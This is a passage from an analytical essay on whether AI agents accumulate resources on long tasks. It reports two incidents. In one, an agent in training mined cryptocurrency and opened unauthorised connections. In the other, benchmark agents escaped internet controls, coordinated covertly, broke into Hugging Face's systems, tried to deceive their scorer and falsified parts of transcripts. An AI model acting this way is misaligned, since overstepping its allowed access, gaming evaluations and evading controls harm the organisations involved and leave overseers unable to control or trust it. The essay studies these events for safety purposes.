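The gap between benchmark and workplace performance is ambiguous evidence about accumulation. Agents might do worse at work because they lack access or information that METR's tasks supply, or because the instructions are vague or the code is unfamiliar. Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that agents can already handle a week of ordinary work, but it doesn't measure how much of that work would go better with more resources.

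### Mining cryptocurrency during training

The first incident happened while developers at Alibaba were training ROME, a model that writes and runs code as an agent. *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' report, describes how the company's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

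The agent had used some of its training processors for mining. In another case, it had opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside the company. The task prompts included no instructions to do either, and the agent didn't need to do either to complete its tasks.

The developers don't identify the tasks in their account of the incident or say how long they would take a person. ROME's training data included many software jobs with automatic tests, based on reported bugs and similar material, so the tasks may well have been closer to hours than weeks of human work. When the incident occurred, even the best models had horizons of only a few hours on METR's tasks.

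The developers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that the mining served some further goal, but they don't identify one. Money could help an agent pass a software test only if the agent could spend it on something useful before the episode ended, and nothing in their account suggests that it could. The agent may have repeated a pattern from code it had seen in training, or it may have had a use for the money that nobody discovered.

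The agent acquired computing power, but the task probably didn't offer an accumulation opportunity. The incident is evidence that the agent had the ability, and sometimes the disposition, to divert computing power, but not that doing so had a payoff. In this respect the agent resembles the simple agent that collected far more keys than it could use.

### The Hugging Face incident

The second incident involved far more agents and a clearer purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

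*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed independent account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

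The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible by mistake, because the specified weakness couldn't be used to break into the software. Such a task has no human completion time, since nobody could finish it as intended. By the measure from the worked models, a means that makes an impossible task possible counts as a 100% time saving. An agent that treats a passing score as completion therefore has a strong reason to look for outside means, however short the task would normally be.

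The agents gained helpers, internet access, access to other organisations' computers, and information about how the benchmark might score them, all of which closely fit the definition of means. Some agents also invested by running experiments that others could learn from, at the risk of failing their own task. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

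Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had already found a way to produce the required proof for any of their tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they set out to learn how to deceive the scorer. Investigators had first thought the agents were after the test answers. A month earlier, in late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for those answers. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

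The agents were wrong about this. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have submitted the proof straight away. The attack therefore seemed useful only because the agents misunderstood the test. An observer who knew the real scoring rules and calculated whether more access was worthwhile would have predicted no attack.

The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway, so their disposition is an important part of the explanation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back more than two months before the incident and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. The models were also running under unusual conditions, with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says an unreleased internal research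 model was the main driver. The company's technical report, OpenAI (2026), concludes that the company's product guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe.

Conclusions about the agents' aims are still tentative. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked. The Decoder reports that METR wants a full investigation of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR expects this could take weeks or months.

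### Long tasks, or means within reach?

In both incidents, the agents already had access to what they used. ROME's agent was running on servers with valuable processors. The ExploitGym agents shared an internal service for installing software, and some of them noticed the others through it. Neither incident required an agent to spend weeks building a position from nothing, as a company founder might.

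There is also little sign that the length of the assignment caused the behavior. The purpose of the mining is unknown, and the cheating on ExploitGym began mostly with impossible tasks. Length could still contribute, because agents fail more often on long tasks and an agent that keeps failing has more reason to look for outside help. But an agent has the same reason to look for help when it can't do a short task.

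Longer work also gives an agent more time to come across something it can take. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a security gap in each hour it runs. Its chance of finding at least one is then 0.8% in eight hours and 9.5% in a hundred. Incidents would therefore be more common on long runs even if what the agent could take were no more useful there. This effect depends on how long the agent runs, not on how long a human would take to complete the task. Running more agents also makes a discovery more likely. If 20,000 agents each ran for one hour, about 20 would find a gap, and if the agents could communicate, one discovery could be enough for all of them.

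Agents given a very long task and plenty of resources don't always use those resources. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents worked on the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors had worked on these questions for months, far longer than people need for most benchmark tasks. The agents had six days, computing power and thousands of dollars in credit for AI models. They could check how much they had spent, and the researchers running the test encouraged them to use up the budget.

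Both runs ended hours before the deadline with less than half of the credit spent, and the authors rejected both papers. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first day, often after testing them on poor or artificial data. They didn't invest in better data early on, which might have been worthwhile. Two runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that an agent with a long task, ample resources and permission to use them can still leave much of those resources unused.

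Reported incidents are also a biased sample. Alibaba discovered the mining because it set off a firewall alert, not because anything looked wrong in the training results. An agent that used a little more computing power than it needed, or rented a second server with a budget it was allowed to spend, would probably not trigger an alert. Companies may also choose not to publish the incidents they discover.

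The total number of agents in the Hugging Face incident is known only roughly, as "tens of thousands". If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them joined the message board and no more than 3.5% took part in the attack. But many of the others may never have come across the board, so we can't assume they had the opportunity and declined it. ROME's developers mention several runs with violations but don't say how many episodes had none.

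Without such totals, even a long list of incidents wouldn't show whether longer tasks carry more risk. Suppose developers reported ten incidents, eight of them on tasks that take a person more than eight hours. If tasks that long made up 90% of the work agents did, incidents would be less than half as common on long tasks as on short ones. The two incidents show that agents sometimes take computing power or access that nobody asked them to acquire. To find out whether agents do this more often on longer tasks, developers would also have to record the assignments on which an agent could have taken something useful but didn't.
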